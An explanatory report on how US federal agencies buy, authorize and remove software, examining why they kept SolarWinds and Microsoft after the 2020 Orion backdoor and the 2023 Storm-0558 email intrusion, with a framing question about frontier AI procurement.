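# Why US Agencies Kept Their Software Vendors After Major Security Failures, and What That Suggests for Frontier AI

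## How federal agencies buy, approve and remove software

US federal agencies do much of their daily work on commercial software, from email and documents to the tools that watch their networks for attacks. Three of their vendors had major failures between 2020 and 2024. In 2020, Russian spies entered federal networks through a monitoring product made by SolarWinds. In 2023, Chinese hackers read senior officials' email on Microsoft's cloud. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Agencies kept all three vendors. They have since begun to use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and may have to decide what to do about one whose safety is in doubt.

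The three cases are meant to show whether agencies kept these vendors because repair was the better choice or because leaving had become too hard. If leaving was too hard, an agency with doubts about an AI model could also find that model too hard to drop.

### Who decides

An agency's chief information officer (CIO) runs its technology and largely decides which products it depends on. An authorizing official formally accepts the security risk of running a system by signing an authorization. In practice, this official may be the CIO or a deputy. The contracting officer signs the contract and can change or end it, but does not judge whether the software is secure.

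The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, oversees information security policy across the government under Title 44 of the U.S. Code. OMB also decides which kinds of cloud service need a central security review.

That review is the job of FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. It covers cloud services, which run in the vendor's data centres and which agencies use over the internet. The Obama administration set FedRAMP up in 2011 to speed the move to the cloud, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Before then, each agency vetted services itself, and agencies sometimes read the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP was designed so that every agency could reuse a review done once, an approach summed up as "do once, use many times" in a phrase quoted by ProPublica, an investigative news organization. By July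 2024 agencies had reused reviews hundreds of times across more than 300 services, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), the memo in which the then director of OMB reset the programme's rules. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. It is small for its job, with roughly two dozen employees and $10 million a year when ProPublica examined it.

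Agency officials must accept the risk of using a product themselves, even if FedRAMP has approved it. Many people in government and outside it have long taken a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted that risk, but FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* makes clear that it never meant this. The programme now calls its own decision a "certification" and leaves the word "authorization" to the agencies.

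Officials also disagree about how far FedRAMP should investigate a product's security. Young wanted an expert programme that could test vendors' security claims. GSA has since told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide. Agencies, however, often lack the staff to review products thoroughly themselves. A product can therefore pass every stage without any government official confirming first-hand that it is secure.

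The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, gets involved mostly after a product is in use. It watches for threats to civilian federal networks and can order civilian agencies to deal with them.

### One product, from purchase to renewal

When a department wants to move its email and documents to a vendor's cloud suite, the CIO's staff say what they need and the contracting officer runs the competition. Rejecting a product is easiest at this stage because nobody depends on it yet, but the department may not know much about its security yet. Under Young's memo, an agency may make FedRAMP approval a condition of winning the contract only if enough vendors could still compete, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. A vendor can therefore win a contract before finishing the security review.

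The vendor then hires an outside assessor to check the suite against federal standards. FedRAMP decides which firms may do this work, but the vendor chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who cannot get the necessary information can decline to recommend the product, but risks losing a client. GSA told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The same is true of auditors in other fields, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on each firm meeting those expectations.

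Next, the department's authorizing official reads the assessment and the vendor's documents, and can refuse, ask for changes, or sign. Draft rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) published in May require this signature before a cloud service is used in a federal system, but they do not require the agency to wait for FedRAMP. On the agency route, the department can start using the suite as soon as its official signs, while FedRAMP's public catalogue, the Marketplace, lists the product as "in process". Microsoft's GCC High, a suite for sensitive government data, spread through the federal government this way while FedRAMP's reviewers were still asking questions about it.

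FedRAMP's director can still reject the product, but by then the department has already moved its email. Approval makes the next sale easier, because a second agency must presume that the existing assessment is adequate for its own authorization, up to the level of sensitivity that the assessment covers. To overcome that presumption, the agency must show a "demonstrable need" for more security, or find the existing file wholly or substantially deficient and record its reasons. The rule keeps dozens of agencies from wasting time and money on the same checks, but it also means that officials must do more to justify rejecting a product than accepting it.

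Once the suite is running, the vendor has to keep its certification. The 2026 rules call for a report every quarter, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Those rules took effect in July 2026 and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). A vendor that neglects its continuing duties loses the certification. FedRAMP's draft would have agencies read each report and tell FedRAMP if its contents might lead them to stop using the service. FedRAMP can also open a special review of any product it has approved if its board of senior federal technology officials agrees.

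However, nobody in government checks each change to the product before it goes live. Under Young's memo, FedRAMP is to let approved vendors release changes and fixes at their own pace, and to monitor how a vendor manages change instead of the individual changes. This gets security fixes to agencies faster, but the software an agency runs in its third year may differ a good deal from what its official authorized.

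An agency's last routine chance to drop a vendor comes when the contract expires. It can let the contract lapse without an outside order or proof that the vendor was at fault, but it needs a replacement that works on the day the old service stops.

### Three kinds of failure

What an agency can usefully do after a failure depends on where the failure happened.

In a breach of the vendor, attackers get into the vendor's own systems and take the data customers keep there, as in the 2023 theft of official email from Microsoft's cloud. An agency can lose data this way even if its own computers are secure, and it can't patch the flaw itself. It must either trust the vendor to fix the flaw or move its data elsewhere.

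In a breach through the vendor's product, attackers use the software to get into the customer's network, as happened to agencies running SolarWinds' Orion, a network-monitoring product. The agency can disconnect the software at once, although it may still have to hunt for intruders already inside.

A vendor can cause an outage without an attacker, as CrowdStrike did with an update that did its damage within hours. Removing the product afterwards would not have reversed the damage, and would have left an agency's computers unprotected until it installed a replacement.

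The first two kinds can occur together. CISA explained in *ED 21-01*, its emergency order on the SolarWinds attack, that the hackers had long had secret access to the company's build process, the system that turns source code into a finished product. They breached the vendor before they breached its customers. All three kinds bear on security in law. Title 44 defines information security to include availability, meaning "timely and reliable access to and use of information", so the definition covers outages as well as thefts.

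### What the government can do about a failed product

The possible responses run from a recommendation that agencies may ignore to a ban across the government.

| Response | What happens to the product | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It stays in use | Nobody; CISA, FedRAMP or a review board can recommend |
| Required patch or setting | It stays in use with changes | CISA for civilian agencies; any agency for itself |
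| Suspension | It goes out of use for a time, with conditions for its return | CISA for civilian agencies, by emergency directive; any agency for itself |
| Non-renewal | It stays until the contract ends | The agency, through its contracting officer |
| Withdrawal | It goes, with no plan to bring it back | The agency's leadership, CIO or authorizing official |
| Government-wide ban | It goes everywhere, and agencies may not buy it again | Congress or the President; or Homeland Security, Defense and the intelligence director, each for its own agencies |

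The best-known source of advice after a large incident was the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a panel of officials and private experts that investigated what had gone wrong and recommended changes to industry and government. It could not fine vendors or cancel their contracts. The government established the board in September 2021, and its third review covered the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. The board stopped work when Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

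CISA routinely requires civilian agencies to patch software through standing orders called binding operational directives. The current one, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, ranks repairs by risk: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Deadlines can be very short. In late October 2026, CISA gave agencies until Thursday of that week to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). A directive can also impose settings. In December 2024, CISA ordered civilian agencies to adopt its secure configurations for cloud services (Friedman 2024, *CISA issues binding operational directive to agencies on adopting cloud security guidelines*). Orders like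 these are written for products that agencies are expected to keep.

When a threat to an agency's information security is substantial, Title 44 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency directive ordering "any lawful action" in the operation of the affected system. That power has passed to CISA's director. In December 2020, CISA used this power to make civilian agencies disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately. Department CIOs had until noon on Monday 14 December to attest that this had been done, and agencies could not reinstall the software until CISA told them how. For cloud services, FedRAMP passes the directive on to vendors and collects their responses for the whole government, according to its *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*.

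When CISA uses this power, it must give its reasons, say how long the directive will last, choose the least intrusive means available and keep to the shortest practicable period. These limits make the power better suited to suspending a product than to removing a vendor permanently. CISA wrote the SolarWinds order expecting that agencies would eventually use Orion again. When it later set conditions for doing so, it required each agency to assess the risk and accept whatever remained. This returned the decision to the officials who had originally authorized the product.

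CISA's directives bind only civilian agencies. They do not apply to national security systems, or to systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies operate. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence hold the corresponding authority there. CISA could therefore order the Treasury to shut off a product that the Pentagon keeps running.

An agency can choose non-renewal or withdrawal on its own without an emergency, but it must also find the money, a replacement and the resolve to act. If FedRAMP revokes a product's certification, other agencies can no longer presume that its security file is adequate, but each agency already using the product must still decide what to do.

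The usual legal route for a ban is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A council of agencies assesses a supplier and recommends action. Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*. An order can bar agencies from signing, renewing or extending contracts, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

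The first published order came only in September 2025, when the intelligence director excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Homeland Security followed with an order for civilian agencies, signed on 31 July 2026 and published on 30 October. It barred new purchases, required removal within 180 days, and gave agencies 60 days to request an exception by offering a compelling justification and other safeguards (Wiley Rein, 2026, *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*). One reason Homeland Security gave was the deep access that Acronis tools have to the systems they protect. Security software from most other vendors, including CrowdStrike, has much the same access, so access alone cannot explain why Acronis was excluded.

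The Homeland Security order applies automatically to contracts that civilian agencies issue after its publication, but it binds contractors under older contracts only after a contracting officer adds it to them. Congress can act more directly. In December 2022 it passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which gave OMB 60 days to write rules for removing the Chinese-owned video app from federal devices. Lawmakers were concerned about the app's ownership and acted without waiting for a breach.

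## The SolarWinds compromise and the return of its software

On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, which many of them used to monitor their networks. The order came closer to removing a vendor than any that followed the other failures. Five days later, CISA published the first rules for switching some copies back on. By early January, agencies whose networks showed no sign of further intrusion could run Orion again if they met a list of conditions. Orion may have returned so quickly because SolarWinds had fixed it, or because agencies could not manage without it.

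### How the backdoor got into Orion

The attackers worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to the US government. They had access to SolarWinds' systems long before they tampered with its product. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, reports that they used stolen credentials to access the company's development environment, internal systems and Office 365 accounts for at least nine months before October 2019. The company's investigators could not tell how the attackers first got in, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a phishing message.

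In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They placed a tool, later named SUNSPOT, in the build system to add a backdoor called SUNBURST to Orion during the build. They left the source code alone, so a programmer checking it would have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds then signed the finished files with its own certificate, which customers' computers use to check that an update is genuine. The updates it released between March and June 2020 carried the backdoor. Agencies that installed them promptly, as security officials usually advise, gave the attackers access.

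Once installed, the backdoor contacted an internet domain that the attackers controlled, using a different address for each victim and disguising the traffic as Orion's own. The attackers could then pick victims and direct the backdoor on those networks to a second server, from which they could issue commands. FireEye, the security company that exposed the attack, found that the backdoor stopped running if it detected an analyst's test environment. The backdoor also varied the delay between contacts, which made a pattern harder to spot.

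Orion was a valuable target because of the access it needs. It monitors servers, network equipment and applications across an organization, and administrators commonly give it "pervasive privileges", according to CISA's alert on the attack, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*. An intruder who controls the Orion server can use its powerful accounts on any system that trusts them. A retired senior official quoted in FedScoop's *SolarWinds’ federal footprint is large, and compromise is a ‘nightmare scenario’* said that people put monitoring tools like Orion in "the most sensitive parts of their network".

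FireEye discovered the backdoor after attackers used it to steal about 300 of the company's security tools, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). A FireEye executive told SolarWinds' chief executive about the backdoor on 12 December 2020, according to a SolarWinds filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). By then customers had been installing it for about nine months without SolarWinds or the government noticing.

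### How many customers the attackers reached

SolarWinds told investors on 14 December that it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers with active maintenance contracts. It believed fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a version with the backdoor, according to the filing quoted by Paganini (2020), in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Most of these 18,000 were exposed to a break-in but did not suffer one, though many news reports treated them all as victims.

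In May 2021 SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 customers. Some of the 18,000 had downloaded the bad update without installing it, and others had installed it on a server with no internet access. Among the rest, a sample of internet address lookups suggested that very few servers had communicated with the attackers. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the government's count was similar. Officials identified nine federal agencies and roughly 100 private companies that the attackers targeted, according to SecurityWeek.

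The two counts may not cover the same victims. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, said in remarks quoted by ProPublica that nearly a third of the wider campaign's victims had never used SolarWinds software. In some cases the attackers had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts. Banning Orion on the first day would therefore not have stopped the campaign.

Early reports said the breached agencies included the departments of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the last of which includes CISA. ProPublica later also named the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. At the Treasury, the attackers got into dozens of email accounts, including those of its most senior officials.

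### Forged logins and the Microsoft engineer's warning

The backdoor let the attackers into an agency's own network, but much of what they wanted was email stored in Microsoft's cloud. One way they reached it was by forging proof of identity.

Many organizations used Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which lets staff sign in once to open almost everything they need, on office servers and in the cloud. After checking the user's identity, AD FS issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, in a standard format called SAML. It signs the token with a private key. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the user in without asking for a password.

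An intruder with enough control of the network can copy that key and sign tokens in anyone's name. The security company CyberArk described this technique in 2017 and called it "Golden SAML". The cloud service accepts the forged tokens because their signatures are valid. The intruder therefore gets past extra login checks, such as codes sent by text message, and looks like an ordinary employee in the logs.

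Disconnecting Orion did not stop attackers from using a key they had already stolen. CISA warned that if attackers had forged tokens or taken administrators' credentials, fixing individual computers and accounts would probably not remove them. The affected organization would have to treat its whole identity system as compromised and might have to rebuild much of its network.

A Microsoft engineer, Andrew Harris, told ProPublica in a story published in June 2024 that he had found this weakness in 2016 and pressed the company for years to deal with it. He said Microsoft's security response centre turned him down because an attacker would first need to break into a server on the customer's premises. Harris then went to the managers responsible for the product and suggested telling customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix.

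By Harris's account, the managers agreed that the problem was serious but refused to act quickly. One objection was that a public warning would tip off attackers. The others were commercial, and he recalled a manager telling him that the choice "was a business decision, not a technical one". Turning the feature off would have stopped federal employees from logging in to cloud services with their smart cards, at a time when Microsoft was hoping to win a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. The feature also gave Microsoft an advantage over a rival, Okta.

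Harris left in August 2020, four months before the attack became public. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the same feature. It began offering a long-term alternative to AD FS in 2022.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment of the weakness had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". In 2021 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. He said they had used Golden SAML in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, though he accepted that there were other victims. Smith also testified that Microsoft learned of the technique from CyberArk's 2017 publication. ProPublica reported in a follow-up that when a congressman asked him in June 2024 whether this testimony was wrong, Smith replied that he had not yet read the original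 story.

Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, and his account of the managers' motives rests largely on his memory of private conversations. But three former colleagues recalled him complaining at the time, and a New York police official confirmed that Harris had warned the department. Microsoft's point about industry consensus also has some support. Before publishing, CyberArk described the technique to a private group of about ten security researchers, and the others in the group dismissed it.

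If Harris is right, the government's reliance on single sign-on was one of Microsoft's reasons for leaving the weakness in place. Dependence on a product can make it harder to repair as well as to replace.

### The order to disconnect

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 the day after FireEye's call. It covered every Orion version from 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1 (hotfix 1, a small urgent update). Agencies had to take these versions offline at once and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so.

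CISA explained in the order that attackers were already exploiting Orion and that agencies used it widely to monitor traffic on major federal networks. It judged that a break-in was likely and would do grave damage, and it knew of no other way to reduce the risk.

The order also required agencies with the right expertise to copy the memory or disks of their Orion servers for investigators before starting the clean-up. All agencies had to remove any accounts the attackers controlled, then treat every machine Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those machines and reset every password or key that Orion stored. For a department that monitored most of its network with Orion, this could have meant rebuilding most of the network. On 6 January, CISA replaced the rebuilding requirement with narrower rules.

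The order did not require agencies to disconnect AD FS, even though the attackers were abusing it too. Later guidance barred agencies only from using it for Orion logins. Many federal employees signed in to their work through AD FS, so shutting it off overnight would have been far more disruptive than losing a monitoring tool.

CISA planned for Orion to return, since its directive was to last until every agency had applied "the forthcoming patch" or until CISA ended it in some other way. CISA had therefore ordered the suspension before SolarWinds had a patch that CISA was willing to let agencies use.

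### How agencies could reconnect

The first rules for reconnecting Orion came on 18 December. By then investigators knew that only a few of the versions covered by the original order contained the backdoor. Agencies could switch the others back on if they met the conditions in CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020). The installation must never have run a backdoored version, and the agency had to search its network for signs of the attackers and find none. It also had to cut the Orion server off from the internet and formally accept the remaining risk.

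CISA had not yet decided whether to let agencies install SolarWinds' patches, so an agency that reconnected in those first days had to run old software with known flaws. CISA said this carried "significant risk".

On 30 December, CISA announced that the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined a newer version, 2020.2.1 HF2, and verified that the known malicious code was gone. Agencies had until the end of the next day to update every copy of Orion still connected to a federal network to that version. Copies that had contained the backdoor had to stay off.

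A fuller set of rules followed on 6 January 2021. CISA sorted federal networks by what investigators had found on them.

| Category | What investigators found | Could the agency run Orion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network had never run a version with the backdoor | Yes, after updating it |
| 2 | The network had run a bad version, but the backdoor had at most made its first contact | Yes, after a forensic investigation, a report to CISA and a full rebuild of the Orion system |
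| 3 | The attackers had gone further | Not without consulting CISA, which could set extra conditions |

Any agency that wanted to use Orion had to install at least the version that the NSA had checked. It had to assess the risk itself and accept any that remained. It also had to block the Orion servers from the public internet, keep their activity logs for at least 180 days and have its security staff monitor them. It had to run Orion's main server, web server and database on separate machines. It had to install new updates within 48 hours, a demanding rule given that an update had delivered the backdoor. An agency rebuilding a server that had run a compromised version also had to change every password and key that the server had used.

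Agencies with Category 3 networks took longer. In April 2021, CISA gave them until noon on 16 July to carry out its instructions for finding and evicting the attackers. The directive remained in effect until January 2026, when CISA closed it along with nine others (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). CISA said that the order had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

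### Why the suspension did not become a withdrawal

The best argument for letting Orion return was that SolarWinds had a fix and the NSA had checked it. The NSA's finding came 17 days after the order to disconnect. Most customers with the backdoor had no further intrusion, so many agencies could hope to show that their networks were clean. The law also favored Orion's return, because it required CISA to use the least intrusive means for the shortest practicable time.

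A permanent ban also would not have evicted attackers who had already moved on to other systems or stolen the keys to an agency's logins. It could have made them harder to find, because agencies would have lost a tool for monitoring their networks. In January CISA told agencies to weigh the risks of Orion against its benefits for "agency network visibility".

Leaving would also have been expensive. FedScoop pointed out at the time that agencies that cut ties with SolarWinds would have to replace its software. The retired official it interviewed thought the clean-up alone could take months and cost millions of dollars. An agency that left would have had to find the money and staff for a new monitoring system while still looking for spies.

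In the same January guidance, CISA also gave serious reasons to stay away from Orion. The NSA had confirmed only that the known malicious code was gone. The attackers had long had secret access to the build process and probably knew Orion well enough to find other weaknesses in it. SolarWinds later said the attackers had moved files that it believed contained Orion's source code.

CISA's conditions addressed this risk by limiting what an attacker could do with Orion inside an agency. They set no requirements for SolarWinds' build system, where the attack had begun. The company was still investigating in January. In May, it said that it had substantially finished and believed the attackers were gone. It also described a new process that builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to tamper with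 all three in the same way to avoid detection. This is a substantial repair, but SolarWinds announced it four months after agencies were free to resume using Orion.

The decision to allow Orion back was therefore defensible on security grounds, though it relied more on a checked patch and tight restrictions than on SolarWinds having fixed its own problems. It is much harder to establish whether individual agencies returned because they trusted the patch or because they had no practical alternative.

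### What happened to SolarWinds

At the time, SolarWinds's survival looked uncertain. Orion products brought in about $343 million, or roughly 45% of the company's revenue, according to a company filing cited by KrebsOnSecurity. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wondered whether any customer would go back to the software after the government had ordered it shut off.

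Nobody has published a count of how many federal agencies reconnected Orion, how many replaced it, or how many kept it for a while and then let their contracts lapse. CISA may have known more at the time, because it required status reports from departments' chief information officers twice in January 2021.

The number of agencies that had Orion before the attack is uncertain. The Pulse of GovCon, a market research firm, searched federal contract records for FedScoop and found at least 32 agencies that had bought it since 2006, through 204 known contracts, some of which went to 48 resellers. The firm called its figures a minimum because the records miss some purchases, but some of the 32 agencies may have stopped using Orion before 2020. FedScoop listed six buyers with contracts still running when the attack came to light: the Army, the Department of Energy, the Department of Veterans Affairs,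 the Internal Revenue Service, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center. A running contract does not prove that an agency switched the software back on.

SolarWinds' accounts are better evidence about its customers as a whole. In February 2022 the company reported revenue of $718.6 million for 2021, almost the same as the $716.8 million for 2020. Both figures exclude N-able, a business it spun off in July 2021. Sales of new licences fell by about a fifth, from $144.0 million to $114.6 million. Revenue from maintenance contracts, which existing customers pay for, rose slightly to $479.4 million.

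This is roughly what one would expect if new buyers were wary and existing customers found it hard to leave, but also if existing customers were satisfied with the repair. Some of the missing licence buyers may have chosen a subscription instead, since subscription revenue grew by $20 million that year. The attack cost SolarWinds about $33 million in 2021 after insurance payments, less than 5% of its revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the company in 2023.

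Some customers left or cut back. The maintenance renewal rate for 2021 was 88%, according to an earnings call transcribed by Fintool. It rose to 96% in 2023 and 97% in 2024, according to SolarWinds' *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to investors. Revenue reached $796.9 million in 2024, and in February 2025 the company agreed to sell itself to Turn/River Capital, a private equity firm.

The renewal rate may somewhat overstate customer loyalty. SolarWinds calculates it in dollars, comparing what customers pay to renew with what they paid before, so a price rise can hide some departures. The company's total of more than 300,000 customers is an even weaker measure of loyalty, because it includes everyone who has ever bought a perpetual licence, whether or not they still use it.

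The federal government's share of these figures is unknown. In early 2022 SolarWinds was still warning investors that it might lose federal sales, and its report for 2024 lists federal governments among its customers. Neither statement shows how many US agencies stayed, and the company's total revenue could have recovered even if several had left for good.

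## Storm-0558 and the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft

When Chinese hackers read official email on Microsoft's cloud in 2023, agencies could not disconnect the compromised system, as they could with Orion in December 2020. The email was on Microsoft's servers, the attackers got in through Microsoft's login system, and only Microsoft could shut them out.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments and the House of Representatives. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the main public account of the attack. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. None of the Board's 25 recommendations was for agencies to leave Microsoft or use it less.

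### How a stolen key opens a mailbox

Like the SolarWinds attackers, Storm-0558 got into mailboxes by forging login tokens. The login system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so a forger needs the secret key.

The SolarWinds attackers copied signing keys from individual customers, and each key gave them access to one organization's accounts. Storm-0558 had a key belonging to Microsoft itself and could use it, along with a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, to open essentially any mailbox worldwide on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

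Cloud companies ordinarily limit the damage from a stolen key in two ways. They rotate keys, or replace them regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working, and they restrict each key to one group of accounts. Microsoft had stopped rotating its consumer keys, and the account restriction failed because of a programming mistake.

### The 2016 key and the validation flaw

Microsoft ran separate login systems for consumers and organizations. It had designed the consumer system more than 20 years earlier, and staff changed its keys manually and infrequently. Microsoft automated key changes in the system for organizations and intended to do the same for consumers, but the Board found that it had not done so by the time of the attack.

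Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual rotation process. It had planned to retire a key created in 2016 by March 2021, but put this off because of difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems. It also had no automatic alert to tell staff when a key in service was too old. The 2016 key therefore still worked in 2023.

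Microsoft had some reason to stop changing keys manually, because a botched change can cut off customers immediately, while an old key does no harm until someone steals it. But stopping made an automated process urgent, and the Board faulted Microsoft for not making it a priority.

The key should still have given access only to consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also gave access to government accounts. In September 2018, the company began publishing the public keys for both systems in one place because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. An application using the shared list had to check both that a signature was valid and that the right kind of key had made it.

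Microsoft updated its written instructions to explain the second check, but did not build it into the software libraries that developers used to verify signatures. When Exchange Online moved to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the libraries performed both checks and added none of their own. Exchange Online then accepted consumer-key signatures on requests for an organization's email.

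### What the attackers took

The earliest activity Microsoft found dates from mid-May 2023. Microsoft normally kept the logs it was using for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, according to the Board, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers' victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's top official for East Asia. The hackers also read the email of Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee. Some of the first accounts that the State Department found compromised belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June.

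Besides the 22 organizations, the group got into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The foreign victims included four government bodies, three private organizations and four educational ones.

These numbers are small for a key that could open almost any mailbox, and the attackers' choices seem to have limited the harm more than Microsoft's defences did. Microsoft believes the group held back to lower its chances of being caught. The cloud security company Wiz concluded that the key could also sign tokens for many other kinds of application, and the Board agreed that the attackers could have reached other Microsoft cloud services. After studying its logs, Microsoft was confident that they had used the key only on Exchange Online.

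### How the State Department caught it

The State Department's security staff noticed odd activity in the department's mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. The department had worked out which applications normally opened its mail and how they behaved, so the rule could flag unusual access.

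Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on Friday, 16 June.

State's team could use the log only because the department paid for G5, Microsoft's more expensive government licence bundle. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the same logging. Using the log also required staff who could analyze it. State's team had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes, and the Board heard that few organizations studied this very large log in detail. Smaller organizations would have found that difficult.

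Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and it did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June. Between 21 and 24 June, the attackers got into six State Department accounts beyond the six the department had already found. Following Microsoft's early advice, British investigators lost two days gathering victims' phones and other devices to test a theory that proved wrong.

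Microsoft revoked the key in late June, replaced other signing keys and fixed the flaw in the mail system. Almost immediately, the attackers began using phishing to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested to Microsoft that the forged tokens no longer worked.

The Commerce Department fared worse than State. Microsoft told it about the breach on 23 June and turned on G5 logging, but could not supply earlier logs because it had not collected them for customers without a G5 licence. Microsoft initially dated the theft to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce also asked for logs that Microsoft's own security teams used, but received only some of them and could not fully assess what it had lost.

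Commerce collected the devices of the few affected users and temporarily stopped using their mailboxes, but the department kept its email with Microsoft.

CISA advised agencies to search the MailItemsAccessed log for signs of the attack, but only agencies with G5 could do so. When CISA re-created the method of stealing email, it found that the attackers could not have avoided leaving traces in that log, so agencies that had not bought it lacked a record that would have exposed the theft.

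Individual victims also depended on Microsoft, because only Microsoft could identify most of them. Some mistook its warnings for spam. Bacon thought his warning looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed his password directly. He learned a month later, when the FBI contacted him, that hackers had read his mail.

### The dispute over paying for logs

CISA had objected to Microsoft's charges for security logs before the attack. Over several years its staff had identified logs that were critical for catching intruders but cost extra on the basic enterprise licence, according to its July 2023 announcement. Its director, Jen Easterly, said the agency had been working with Microsoft on the problem for a year.

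Microsoft gave in on 19 July 2023, eight days after it first disclosed the attack. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised customers on its standard audit service detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of log data at no extra cost. It also doubled the default retention period for their logs from 90 days to 180.

The expanded logs took months to reach all agencies. In February 2024, after about six months of trials with a pilot group, CISA announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit service would get them, whatever its licence. That August a CISA official, Jeff Greene, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that all federal agencies now had the logs that State had used and that organizations were detecting threats with them. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook to help customers use the logs.

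Customers still had to pay for the premium service to get longer log storage, tools for judging how far an intruder had got, and support for moving log data into other software. Directions on Microsoft (2023), which analyses the company for its customers, reported that some customers and observers thought logs were too basic to security to be sold as a premium feature.

Microsoft pointed out in its announcement that logs do not themselves prevent attacks, and that customers differ in how much they want to store and where. Those are fair reasons to offer a choice of storage, but weaker reasons to charge for a log that showed a customer what had gone wrong at Microsoft. Agencies without G5 would have had to pay more to detect a failure they had not caused and could not fix.

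The Board said cloud companies should stop charging extra for detailed security logs. It noted that some companies besides Microsoft also did this, so an agency that switched vendors might still have had to pay.

CISA negotiated better logs from Microsoft while agencies remained its customers. A large customer can therefore get improvements from a vendor it is not about to leave. But Microsoft agreed only after a year of talks, and just after an embarrassing breach.

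### The theft that Microsoft could not explain

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft said it had finished its main investigation and described how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a file recording what the program was doing. The file should have left out the key, but a software error caused it to be included. Staff then moved the file to a network connected to the internet, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

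Microsoft acknowledged at the time that it had no logs showing the theft, and called this only the most probable explanation. But it presented the key's presence in the crash dump as a finding, and said it had corrected the faults that put the key there.

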